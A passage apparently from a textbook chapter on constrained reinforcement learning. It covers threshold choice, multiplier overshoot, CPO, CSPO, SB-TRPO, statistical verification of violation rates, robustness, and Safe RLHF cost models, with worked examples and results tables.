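Another approach is to start with an allowance of zero, at which the agent should do nothing, and raise it gradually until the agent is useful. After each increase, the designer looks at what the agent does or plans to do, and stops at the first acceptable result. This approach comes from research on low-impact AI, including Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) and later work by Turner and colleagues. In that research, the metric is the agent's overall effect on the world, and a designer may not know what number is reasonable.

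Suppose the owner of the delivery robot with three routes needs an average reward of 8. If the owner raises the allowance in steps of 0.05, they stop at 0.2, when the robot clips the corner of the flower bed on every trip. With steps of 0.5, they stop at 0.5, and the robot crosses the whole bed on more than a third of its trips. Small steps are safer but need more trials, each with a new policy.

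The procedure assumes that the agent becomes useful before it becomes dangerous. If a useful plan needs an allowance of 0.2 and a disastrous one needs only 0.1, the designer reaches the disastrous plan first. Even if the search succeeds, the smallest allowance that gets the job done could still permit more harm than anyone should accept. The designer needs a maximum from some other source, fixed before the search begins, or they will be tempted to keep raising the allowance.

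### Putting the threshold on success

Bohez and colleagues usually put the threshold on reward instead of cost, setting a minimum level of success and training the robot to minimise the cost. They were concerned that robots trained only for success tend to switch their motors rapidly between extremes, which wastes energy and wears out parts. Engineers often know how fast a robot has to walk, even when they don't know how much motor effort is reasonable.

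In one experiment, a simulated humanoid had to stand up with an average score of at least 0.9 out of 1 per step. It scored 0.96, about the same as one trained with the task's standard penalty on effort, and used 80% less effort. When the humanoid had to walk, it slowed down until its score was close to the minimum, averaging 0.90 over the second half of each episode, compared with 0.99 under the standard penalty. A policy trained to meet a minimum score has an incentive to give up any score above it, just as a policy trained under a cost limit has an incentive to use the whole allowance.

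They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at a required speed using as little power as possible. They first rewarded speed without setting a target, and penalised power at four different fixed weights. The robot stood still at one weight and ran at about 1.25 metres per second at the other three. When they instead required a minimum speed between 0.1 and 0.5 metres per second, the robot stayed within 0.05 metres per second of the target on average.

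Whether to put the threshold on reward or on cost matters mainly when conditions change. The two-route delivery robot can earn at least 8 at the lowest cost by taking the short route half the time, which has a cost of 0.5, and a cost limit of 0.5 leads to the same policy. If gardeners then extend the flower bed and the long route's cost rises to 0.2, a robot that must earn 8 has a cost of 0.6. A robot with a cost limit of 0.5 stays at 0.5, but its reward falls to 7.5. When the task gets harder, a cost limit keeps the cost from rising but lets the reward fall, and a minimum reward does the opposite. The owner may prefer a minimum reward when the cost is wear or energy use, but it's a poor choice when the cost is injuries.

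### Setting the limit at deployment

Some systems leave the threshold to be chosen when the policy is in use. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, give the example of an advertising platform whose clients all have different budgets. Training a new policy for each client would be impractical, so one policy has to take the limit as an input. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2020) describes a policy that receives a written rule, where each rule has its own cost function and threshold. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) addresses the separate problem of changes to the cost function itself by learning how the environment behaves separately from what is costly in it.

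Flexibility can be expensive. Bohez and colleagues trained one policy for their four-legged robot on required speeds from 0 to 0.5 metres per second and compared it with policies trained for a single speed. The costs below are in watts and include a penalty for collisions between the robot's legs and body:

| Required speed (m/s) | Policy trained for that speed | One policy for all speeds |
|---|---|---|
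| 0.1 | 127 | 142 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 188 |
| 0.5 | 143 | 361 |
| 0.6 | not trained | 774 |

When the required speed was 0.6, outside the range it had trained on, the shared policy more than doubled its cost and still fell 0.04 short. Bohez and colleagues explain that the robot goes faster by taking longer strides, and that strides much longer than those in training make its legs collide.

Policies that learn from a fixed set of recordings have a similar difficulty with limits that few recordings meet. Lin and colleagues require every episode to stay within the budget and the policy to stay within ε nats of the recorded behaviour. If P is the share of recorded episodes within the budget, the closest policy to the recordings that never exceeds the budget drops the other episodes, and its divergence is ln(1/P). A solution therefore exists only if P is at least e^−ε. With ε = 2.3, at least a tenth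 of the recordings must be within the budget. If only one in 1,000 is, the policy has to move 6.9 nats away. When a solution exists, it excludes the recordings that are over budget and favours those with high reward among the rest. Lin and colleagues say this satisfies the limit with probability one in theory, but in practice a learned model has to approximate the solution.

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains a network to predict the next action in a recording from the reward and cost still to come. At deployment, the operator sets a desired reward and a cost limit, and after each step the system subtracts the reward received and the cost incurred from these targets. A high reward at a low cost may not be achievable just because the operator requests it. In the paper's analysis, the error grows with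 1/α + 2, where α is the probability that the recorded behaviour produces exactly the requested combination. If α falls from 10% to 0.1%, this factor rises from 12 to 1,002. As printed, the paper's inequality for cost limits only how far the cost can fall below the requested value, but a safety guarantee would have to limit how far the cost can rise above that value.

In tests of one policy per task at three limits, cost as a percentage of the limit averaged more than 100% in five of 34 tasks and about 250% in the worst. An average below 100% across the three limits may still include a violation at one of them. For example, a policy whose cost was 150% of the strictest limit, 80% of the middle one and 55% of the loosest would average 95%. The method also still requires choosing numbers before deployment, because training uses a reference cost chosen for each set of recordings.

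If the limit is adjustable, the operator can set it, and may know local conditions better than the developer. The operator can also loosen it whenever it becomes inconvenient. The developer can prevent this by fixing a maximum, and should refuse limits outside the range that training covered.

### Is zero the right limit for a catastrophe?

Zero is the obvious threshold for deaths or explosions, and there are good reasons to choose it. Lin and colleagues point out that a single violation can be catastrophic in safety-critical settings, so a low average is not very reassuring. Training also tends to produce policies that reach whatever limit is set. If a positive limit on fatal accidents binds, the policy is getting more reward than it could with fewer deaths, so it's understandable that someone would refuse to set such a limit.

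When costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore treats a zero budget as a ban on every state-action pair that has a cost. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a hard constraint slightly differently, as a limit equal to the lowest cost any trajectory can have. Researchers commonly assume this minimum is zero, but it may not be.

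A threshold of zero probably isn't feasible for a car on a public road. Other drivers make mistakes, so any policy that drives the car has some probability of collision. Rules can also conflict. Ashton (2020), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, expects that a system with many laws to follow will sometimes have to break one to obey another. He suggests that the laws may need an order of priority, and notes that people in this position might have a defence of necessity. A limit of zero on all violations gives the system no guidance about which law to break.

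A threshold of zero also causes trouble during training. There is never any slack, so every accident raises the multiplier and nothing lowers it. An agent that had many accidents before it learned to drive keeps the same heavy penalty afterward, and may well end up not driving at all. No policy can have a cost strictly below zero either, so Slater's condition fails and the usual bounds on the multiplier no longer apply.

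Part of the disagreement goes away if the designer defines more carefully what counts as a violation. Safety constraints usually treat a drone over a volcano as a violation even if the wind blew it there. Ashton observes that the law often forbids causing an outcome rather than the outcome itself. A limit of zero may be impossible to meet for collisions but is usually achievable for driving through red lights. When a violation depends only on the agent's own choice, and another choice is always available, the designer can block the forbidden action without estimating a violation rate.

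For harms that no policy can rule out, a possible compromise is to find the lowest achievable rate of harm, then maximise reward only among policies that reach it. This respects the view that no amount of reward justifies a death. But if driving more slowly always makes a fatal crash slightly less likely, the compromise leads to a car that barely moves. Insisting on zero risk in such a case means arguing against using the system, which may be the right conclusion. If the system is used, there is some risk whether or not anyone writes it down, and stating a limit at least lets people challenge it.

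### Tolerance and margin

How much harm to tolerate is a question of values, and engineers have no special authority to answer it. The people at risk have a claim to be heard, and legislators or regulators can decide on their behalf. When a constraint puts nobody at risk, such as how often a game character should look at a marker, the games studio can choose the threshold itself.

Someone then has to translate the decision into the metric that training uses. In *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation*, Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues (2024) studied a tanker that delivers water to four villages in a drought. They cite Spanish rules that set a minimum objective of 100 litres per inhabitant per day, but their algorithms use an equality score, which is 1 when everyone has the same amount. The strict policy always moves to the most equal state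 within reach, and the relaxed policies may move to any state whose score is within a chosen ε of that state's score. Four villages with 10 litres per person would score 1, so no limit on this score can guarantee the legal minimum, which would need a second limit in litres.

A designer can occasionally derive the threshold from the true performance required. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses a simulated cleaning task with a built-in gap between the stated objective and the true one. In that task, a hard cap on the cost implies an exact bound on true performance, so a designer could work back from the required performance to the cap. The derivation is specific to the task, and the training method uses a fixed penalty, which doesn't enforce a cap.

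The engineer's own judgement concerns the margin between the tolerated rate and the threshold used in training. Suppose a regulator tolerates violations in 1% of episodes and requires a test that a policy at or above that rate would pass at most one time in twenty. The binomial distribution gives the largest number of violations that the test can allow. A policy needs a true rate well below 1% to be confident of passing:

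| Test episodes | Most violations allowed | True rate that passes about 19 times in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0.017% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.7% |

For a tolerance of 1%, the engineer should therefore train with a threshold of about 0.2% if the test has 1,000 episodes, or about 0.7% if it has 10,000. These figures account only for chance variation in the test results, and they assume that the episodes are independent and resemble real use. The margin should be larger if training tends to overshoot the threshold or if the simulator leaves out some of the hazards. No formula gives the extra margin, so the engineer has to estimate it from earlier runs and from trials outside the simulator.

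Keeping the two numbers separate makes it harder to pass off a change in one as a change in the other. If the margin reduces reward too much, the engineer can shrink it by testing more, without changing the tolerance. For the two-route delivery robot, with a multiplier of 4, training at 0.2% instead of 0.7% loses 0.02 of reward per trip, which the owner can weigh against the cost of 9,000 more test trips.

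## Do trained policies stay within their thresholds?

A safety margin in the threshold helps only if training brings the policy close to that threshold. When a robot trains in a real kitchen, every policy along the way needs to stay within the limit, but in a simulator only the final policy does. In both cases, the final policy also needs to comply when the floor gets wet or a motor wears out. A method can do well on one of these requirements and badly on another.

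### Why multiplier methods overshoot

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy may break its constraint while the multiplier is still adapting. The delivery robot did this for five batches, taking the short route until the penalty stopped it. The robot switched routes abruptly, but a policy that changes gradually can also oscillate.

Let p be the share of trips by the short route. Each extra unit of p adds 4 − λ to the Lagrangian, so gradient ascent changes p at a rate of a(4 − λ) per batch, where a is the policy's step size. The multiplier changes at a rate of η(p − d). If the steps are small enough to treat as continuous, differentiating the first rate and substituting the second gives

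p″ = −aη(p − d).

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The share p swings around d indefinitely, and λ follows a quarter of a cycle behind. With d = 0.1, a = 0.001 and η = 0.1, a robot that starts at p = 0.2 and λ = 4 swings between 0% and 20% every 628 batches. Its average cost over a cycle equals the limit, but its cost is above the limit for half of each cycle.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe the same pattern in control engineering terms. The usual multiplier update is integral control, so the correction depends on the accumulated past error. They saw oscillations or slow-settling overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. In many problems, the curvature of the reward and cost damps the oscillations somewhat, so they eventually die out.

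A high initial multiplier isn't a reliable way to keep a policy within its limit without losing reward. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, started the multiplier at 1,000 for a simple simulated robot, which kept the cost down but could reduce the reward substantially. The multiplier also falls while the policy is under its limit, which leaves little protection if the agent later discovers a higher-cost behaviour. In another of their tasks, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area. It roughly met its limit until around iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose too quickly for the multiplier to keep up.

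### Adding proportional and derivative control

Stooke and colleagues replaced the usual update with a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that combines proportional, integral and derivative terms:

λ = max( 0, K_I·I + K_P·(J_C − d) + K_D·max(0, J_C − J_C,prev) ).

I is the running total of past excesses, which never goes below zero, and J_C,prev is the cost in the previous batch. The proportional term reacts to the current excess before it accumulates. The derivative term reacts to rising costs, even if they are still under the limit. With K_P = K_D = 0, only the ordinary multiplier update remains.

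For the delivery robot, the proportional term adds the missing friction:

p″ = −aK_P·p′ − aη(p − d).

With K_P = 20 and the same starting point, p drops below the limit after 100 batches, reaches a low of just under 9% and then settles at 10% without exceeding it again.

In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, proportional control damped the oscillations in a simulated robot dog's cost at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Increasing the multiplier's step size also removed the oscillations, but it made the multiplier jump between extremes and the robot earned less reward. In a further test, derivative control prevented overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit, which would give a person watching more time to step in.

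The three coefficients depend on the scale of the reward, so a programmer who multiplies all rewards by ten must also multiply the coefficients by ten. Stooke and colleagues avoided this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, and training then went almost identically at reward scales from 0.1 to 10. The policy can still exceed its threshold during training, because the controller reacts only after a cost has been measured.

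### Scaling the correction

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) argues that the correction should also depend on how sensitive the cost is to changes in the policy network. Let g be the excess cost and ‖∇g‖ the length of its gradient. A small step of length s against the gradient lowers the cost by about s‖∇g‖, so the shortest step back to the limit has length of about g/‖∇g‖. For an excess of 5, that is a step of 5 if the gradient has length 1, but only 0.5 if it has length 10. An ordinary multiplier scales the gradient by the same λ in both cases, so its step is ten times as long in the second case, where the step needed is only a tenth as long.

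CSPO (Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization) therefore adds a temporary amount to the multiplier whenever the policy is over its limit:

λ_eff = λ + α·g/‖∇g‖².

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the excess that the extra term is meant to remove. The extra term is zero once the policy complies, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Belouadah and colleagues proved that an update reduces the excess if the excess is above a level proportional to 1/α and the step is small enough. Smaller violations may persist until λ has grown.

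They compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine simulated tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. The table gives average costs near the end of training for seven of the tasks:

| Task | CSPO | PPO with a multiplier | PPO with a PID multiplier | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 24.5 | 24.3 | 25.3 | 19.6 |
| Humanoid | 18.0 | 25.5 | 26.4 | 18.3 |
| Hopper | 7.1 | 22.6 | 21.4 | 28.1 |
| Car Button | 23.4 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 33.3 |
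| Car Goal | 24.0 | 26.8 | 24.6 | 27.4 |
| Point Button | 24.4 | 24.1 | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| Point Goal | 23.7 | 22.0 | 25.1 | 26.9 |

CSPO finished within the limit on all nine tasks. Several of the other methods' results exceed the limit by less than their margin of error, but the costs of about 33 on Car Button clearly exceed it. The PID method also earned low rewards on navigation, with 6.4 on Point Goal compared with CSPO's 23.8. On the half-cheetah task, however, the PID method stayed within the limit at a cost of 24.2 and earned 2,798, compared with CSPO's 2,008.

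These averages are interquartile means, which discard the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so they may not reflect a minority of bad runs. Belouadah and colleagues also chose an α of 0.85 for locomotion tasks and 0.3 for navigation tasks.

The CSPO experiments measured compliance during training by how often each method exceeded the limit and how long it took to recover. The count starts 30% of the way through training, so it leaves out earlier violations. Recovery was slow by a physical robot's standards. CSPO took an average of 6.2 epochs, or more than 120,000 steps of experience, to get back under the limit when the humanoid's cost gradient was steep, and 2.3 epochs when it was flat.

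### Constrained Policy Optimization

Multiplier methods respond to an excess after it has happened. CPO, the method that Tangri and Calliess extended to make Canary, tries to predict the cost of each update before making it. In its practical form, it looks for a change Δ in the network's parameters that will

maximise rᵀΔ subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

Here r and b are the gradients of reward and cost, c is the current cost minus the threshold, and H is the matrix used to approximate the KL divergence caused by a small change. If the policy's cost is 3 below the threshold, an update may raise the predicted cost by up to 3. CPO calculates new multipliers from scratch for every update, so they don't lag behind the policy as an accumulated multiplier does.

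Sampling and approximation errors can still push the policy over its limit. If no update within the trust region is predicted to bring it back within the limit, CPO takes a step chosen only to reduce cost. In either case, CPO then shortens the step until estimates from the sampled data satisfy the requirements.

Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far one update can exceed the threshold. The exact change in cost depends on the states that the new policy will visit, but the data come from the old policy. Using the old states instead causes an error of at most

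2γε/(1 − γ)² × (average total variation distance between the policies).

To define ε, take a state, let the new policy choose one action there, and let the old policy choose every later action. The expected future cost from that state may go up or down compared with using the old policy throughout. The largest such change over all states is ε. Pinsker's inequality limits the average total variation distance to √(δ/2), which gives

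J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)².

The formula is sound, but the numbers are discouraging. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is

0.1414 × 0.99 × ε / 0.0001 ≈ 1,400ε.

If each unsafe step costs 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.07. That condition is hard to meet. Even if the KL limit of 0.01 held in every state, and not just on average, the total variation distance could still be 0.071 in some state. If the best and worst actions there differed by 1 in expected discounted cost, ε could also be 0.071. The bound would then allow the cost to exceed the threshold by 99, so with a threshold of 2.5, even a policy that was unsafe at every step would satisfy it.

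The bound is much tighter for short horizons, with an excess of at most 12.7ε at γ = 0.9. A smaller trust region also tightens it, but dividing δ by 100 divides the factor in front of ε by only ten. The excess doesn't accumulate across updates, because the bound starts from d after every update that satisfies CPO's own constraints. But the proof assumes exact averages and an exact solution, which the working algorithm doesn't have. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would guarantee compliance in theory, but rejected it for practical use because its steps would be too small.

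The case for CPO therefore rests on experiments. In the original ones, it brought the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there, while a multiplier method often over- or under-corrected. In most of these tests, Achiam and colleagues applied the limit to a deliberately inflated cost, equal to the true cost plus a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state. Without that estimate, CPO still nearly met the true limit. Later results were less favorable. Stooke and colleagues note that simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better in the Safety Gym comparison by Ray and colleagues, and CPO ended over the limit on four of the seven tasks in the table above.

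### Asking for no violations at all

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) study the case where the limit is zero. They assume training takes place in a simulator, so they ask only whether the final policy is safe.

They blame CPO's recovery step for much of its poor reward under a zero limit. For example, a robot might start outside a room where one action breaks a vase and another earns a reward. The best policy always enters and never breaks the vase. While the robot still has some chance of breaking the vase, entering more often raises its expected cost. CPO therefore never makes the robot more likely to enter than it was at the start, even though the robot could learn to behave safely once inside. If the robot initially enters half the time, CPO misses at least half of the possible reward.

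SB-TRPO (Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation) asks each update to achieve only a fraction β of the cost reduction available within the trust region. If c* is the lowest cost that any policy in the region can reach, the new policy must satisfy

J_C(new) ≤ J_C(old) − β( J_C(old) − c* ),

and the update otherwise maximises reward. With β = 1, this is CPO. With β below 1, Wagner and colleagues proved that the ideal update converges to the lowest possible cost and to the highest reward available at that cost, provided the numbers of states and actions are finite.

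The practical version mixes two steps, one that raises reward fastest and one that lowers cost fastest. Suppose the reward step would raise the predicted cost by 2 and the cost step would lower it by 4. With β = 0.75, the update must lower the predicted cost by 3. A mixture of one-sixth reward step and five-sixths cost step does this, since 2/6 − 20/6 = −3.

They trained SB-TRPO and ten existing methods on seven tasks, with five runs each and a limit of 0 for all ten baselines. They defined the safety probability as the share of episodes with no violation at all. The table shows most of the results for Point Goal, in which a small robot has to reach a target without touching hazards or vases:

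| Method | Average cost | Episodes without violations | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 18 | 68% | 2.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 42 | 47% | 2.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 17 | 79% | 0.11 |
| CPO | 9.3 | 86% | −1.5 |
| C-TRPO | 8.7 | 88% | −2.5 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 17 | 81% | −2.3 |
| RCPO (Tessler and colleagues' method) | 12 | 85% | 0.0 |
| FOCOPS | 88 | 34% | 6.5 |

The two Lagrangian methods use ordinary multipliers, and C-TRPO is related to CPO and reshapes the trust region to exclude unsafe policies. No method came close to zero cost. The safest robots mostly failed at the task, and their negative rewards mean they tended to move away from the target. SB-TRPO's robot made progress but violated the constraint at least once in about a third of its episodes. Its average cost across all episodes was 18, so the episodes with violations must have averaged roughly 56.

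SB-TRPO had no violations in 98% to 100% of episodes on some of the other, easier tasks: driving a car in a circle and two tasks with speed limits. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the cost signal is too sparse on the harder navigation tasks. The robot incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard, so it learns nothing from a near miss. They recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

They also report a "safe reward", which averages the reward over all episodes but counts any episode with a violation as zero. When rewards are negative, this can rank a less safe policy above a safer one. On Point Goal, CPO's safe reward was −1.3, while a robot that violated the constraint in every episode would score zero.

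### Raising the limit from 0 to 15

One could object that the baselines were designed for positive limits. Wagner and colleagues therefore gave four of them a limit of 15 on four tasks. The share of episodes without violations changed as follows:

| Method | Car Circle | Point Push | Point Goal | Swimmer Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% → 44% | 78% → 64% | 79% → 82% | 33% → 0% |
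| CPO | 99% → 54% | 77% → 61% | 86% → 69% | 99% → 0.1% |
| RCPO | 90% → 61% | 84% → 60% | 85% → 71% | 67% → 0% |
| C-TRPO | 97% → 69% | 83% → 58% | 88% → 66% | 97% → 0.9% |

The swimmer had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. With an allowance of 15, it broke the limit in nearly every episode, as one would expect if trained policies use their full allowance.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that on the easier tasks the allowance made the robots less safe without improving their rewards much. On Car Circle, however, CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 and C-TRPO's from 0.54 to 11, although more episodes counted as zero. SB-TRPO scored 7.5 there, with 99% of episodes free of violations.

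On Point Goal, the allowance nearly eliminated SB-TRPO's advantage. C-TRPO completed 66% of episodes without violations and had a safe reward of 1.2, compared with 68% and 1.6 for SB-TRPO, and these differences are within the variation between runs. TRPO-Lagrangian was the only method that didn't become less safe, but its safe reward fell from slightly positive to slightly negative. So part of SB-TRPO's lead in the main comparison comes from giving the other methods a limit they handle badly. But getting the best results from those methods requires finding a suitable positive limit for each task, and a limit of 15 worked very badly on the swimmer task. With SB-TRPO, β = 0.75 worked reasonably well on all seven tasks.

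### How many clean runs are enough?

The figures for SB-TRPO are averages over the last 50 episodes of each training run. Fifty episodes are enough to compare methods but too few to show that a policy rarely fails.

If a policy violates its constraint in a share p of episodes, it gets through n independent episodes without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest violation rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

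p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Fifty episodes without a violation show only that the violation rate is below about 6%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes if there are no violations, about 4,740 if there is one, and about 6,300 if there are two.

Checking that a policy meets the limit of one serious collision in 36 million car trips would require about 109 million trips without a collision. The fleet of 10,000 cars would need three years to complete them, and any change to the software during that time would mean starting again.

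The test also has to come after the choice of policy. Suppose an engineer has 20 saved policies, each with a true violation rate of 1%, and tests each in 300 episodes. Each policy has a 5% chance of showing no violations, but the chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is 63%. The engineer can either choose one policy before testing or compensate for the number of candidates by running about 600 episodes for each.

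Verifying a limit on average cost can take even more data than verifying a violation rate. If episode costs lie between 0 and M, Hoeffding's inequality says with 95% confidence that the true average is at most

measured average + M·√( ln 20 / (2n) ).

For episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost of 1 per unsafe step, M is 1,000. After 1,000 test episodes, the added term is 39, so we could not verify an average cost below 25 even if no step had been unsafe. Reducing the term to 2.5 takes about 240,000 episodes. Bounds that use the measured variance need fewer episodes when costs are consistently low, but a few episodes with very high costs would undo most of that reduction.

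### Seldonian algorithms

Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2019 to build this kind of test into the learning algorithm. They call the result a Seldonian algorithm, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user specifies a constraint and an acceptable probability of failure, such as 5%. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to find a promising candidate that it expects to pass a safety test.
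3. It uses the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is within the threshold, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

Most methods return a policy whether or not they have evidence that it complies, so the option to return no policy matters. Thomas and colleagues applied an approach with this option to predicting students' grades without bias between men and women, and to adjusting insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients without making low blood sugar more common.

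In reinforcement learning, the data may come from an older policy, in which case the algorithm has to reweight them. Suppose the delivery robot has made 1,000 test trips, taking each route half the time. To evaluate a candidate that takes the short route on 9% of trips, the algorithm gives each short trip a weight of 0.09/0.5 = 0.18 and each long trip a weight of 1.82. The weighted costs lie between 0 and 0.18 and average about 0.09. Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.18 × 0.0387 ≈ 0.007, which gives a bound of about 0.097. This candidate will usually pass a test with a limit of 0.1, but one that takes the short route on exactly 10% of trips will usually fail.

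Reweighting becomes unreliable in long episodes because the weights for successive actions multiply. If each of 100 actions is 10% more likely under the candidate policy, the episode's weight is about 13,800, and one such episode can dominate the estimate.

### Checking the network itself

Formal verification tries to prove that the network's output is acceptable for every input in a given region, instead of testing only a sample of inputs.

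Consider a tiny network that sets a robot's speed from its distance x to an obstacle:

speed = 2·max(0, x − 0.1) + max(0, 0.3 − x) + 0.1.

The designer wants the speed to be at most 0.5 whenever x is between 0 and 0.2. The first max term lies between 0 and 0.1 in this region, and the second lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Adding up the largest values gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6, which is above the limit and so doesn't prove the property. But the two terms can't be at their largest together, so the verifier splits the region in half. For x up to 0.1, the bound is 0 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. For x from 0.1 to 0.2, it is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. The property therefore holds for every distance in the region, including untested ones.

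Marzari and colleagues used this kind of formal verification to measure how closely networks trained with ε-retrain, a method they published in 2024, adhered to a stated behavioural preference. During training, ε-retrain records areas of the state space where the agent violated the preference and starts some later episodes there. The share of episodes that start in those areas falls over time.

A verified share of a region measures volume, so it can differ from the violation rate per step or episode. A network might break the preference in 1% of a region, and the robot might spend half of its time in that 1%. The proof also covers only the network's output. A speed below 0.5 prevents collisions only if the brakes work as expected. Splitting regions becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. The Point Goal robot has 60 inputs, and halving the range of each once produces more than 10¹⁸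 boxes. Verifiers use tighter bounds to avoid most of these splits, but large networks remain difficult to verify.

### When the environment changes

A policy that passed 3,000 clean test runs on dry ground has shown nothing about wet ground. Small errors in a simulator can matter a great deal, because they accumulate over an episode. If the distribution of the next state differs from the simulator's by a total variation distance of 0.001 at each step, the probability of an event during a 1,000-step episode can differ by up to

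1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percentage points.

Most errors do far less harm than this, but accuracy per step doesn't guarantee that the simulator's violation rate is right.

A robust CMDP addresses the problem by requiring the policy to meet its threshold in every environment within a specified set U:

J_C(π, P) ≤ d for every P in U,

where P describes how the environment responds to actions. Suppose that on wet days the delivery robot skids into the flower bed on 5% of its trips by the long route, at a cost of 1. The policy that was best in dry weather takes the short route on 10% of trips, so its expected cost rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. To stay within 0.1 for any skidding rate up to 5%, the robot may take the short route on a share p of trips with

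p + (1 − p) × 0.05 ≤ 0.1,

or at most 5.3%. Its expected reward falls from 6.4 to 6.21, and on dry days it leaves nearly half of its allowance unused. If skidding rates above 10% are possible, no policy meets the robust limit. The designer therefore has to choose U as carefully as the threshold. A set that is too small leaves out real conditions, and one that is too large makes the robot timid or the problem infeasible.

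Another option is to keep updating the multiplier after deployment, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do. This requires no list of possible conditions, but the robot has to damage some flowers before it adjusts. The method is therefore less suitable when a violation could injure someone, such as a pedestrian.

For physical systems, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that safeguards during training and deployment are often still necessary, and distinguishes multiplier methods from hard safety filters. A filter checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that would make a violation unavoidable. For example, a robot moving at v metres per second with a maximum deceleration of b metres per second squared needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so the filter brakes when an obstacle is that close. At 2 metres per second on a dry floor with b = 2, it brakes 1 metre away. If water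 halves the deceleration and the filter still assumes a dry floor, the robot hits the obstacle at 1.4 metres per second. A filter that always assumes a wet floor brakes 2 metres away and prevents the collision on either surface, but the robot loses time around every obstacle when the floor is dry.

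## What if the preference metric is learned from human judgements?

A program can count most of the costs discussed so far, such as steps inside a hazard or time off the ground. When the cost is a score from a model trained on human judgements, what the threshold permits depends on what the scores mean, and comparisons between replies leave much of that meaning undetermined.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

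The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns annotators' choices between two replies to the same prompt into scores. In the form that Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, give for harmfulness, each reply y to a prompt x has a cost c(x,y), and

P(annotator marks A as worse than B) = σ( c(x,A) − c(x,B) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

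Training adjusts the cost model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ( c(worse) − c(better) ) summed over all pairs.

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the model predicts that 73% of annotators will prefer A. If they score 102 and 101, it still predicts 73%. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so the comparisons can't determine the constant. A limit of zero on the average score could therefore permit every policy or none, depending on the constant that training happened to produce.

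The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators never compare replies to different prompts. Suppose two replies about baking bread score 1 and 2, and so do two replies about making poison. Adding 50 to both poison scores would fit the comparisons equally well. The comparisons show which poison reply is worse, but not whether either is worse than the bread replies.

### Giving zero a meaning

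RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, normally trains one reward model on people's overall preferences and then trains a chatbot to score well on it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and trains a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second. Annotators also label each reply as safe or unsafe, and these labels fix the cost model's zero point.

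Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, explain why the labels are enough. A label amounts to one more comparison, between the reply and an imaginary reply that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of zero. The probability that a reply is safe is then σ(−c), and the cost model minimises two further terms along with the one for comparisons:

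- −log σ(−c) for a reply with a safe label
- −log σ(c) for a reply with an unsafe label

Shifting all the scores now increases the loss. A safe reply with a score of −2 adds 0.13 to the loss, but if every score rises by 10, the same reply adds 8. A reply scores zero if annotators would call it safe half the time. The threshold therefore depends on the annotators' instructions, and stricter instructions would move the boundary between safe and unsafe replies without any change to the training code.

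Safe RLHF then solves a CMDP in which each reply is an episode:

maximise E[ r(x,y) ] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E[ c(x,y) ] ≤ d.

The reference policy π_ref is the chatbot before this stage of training, and β is the fixed weight of the penalty on distance from it. PPO trains the chatbot on r − λc, where λ is an ordinary Lagrange multiplier.

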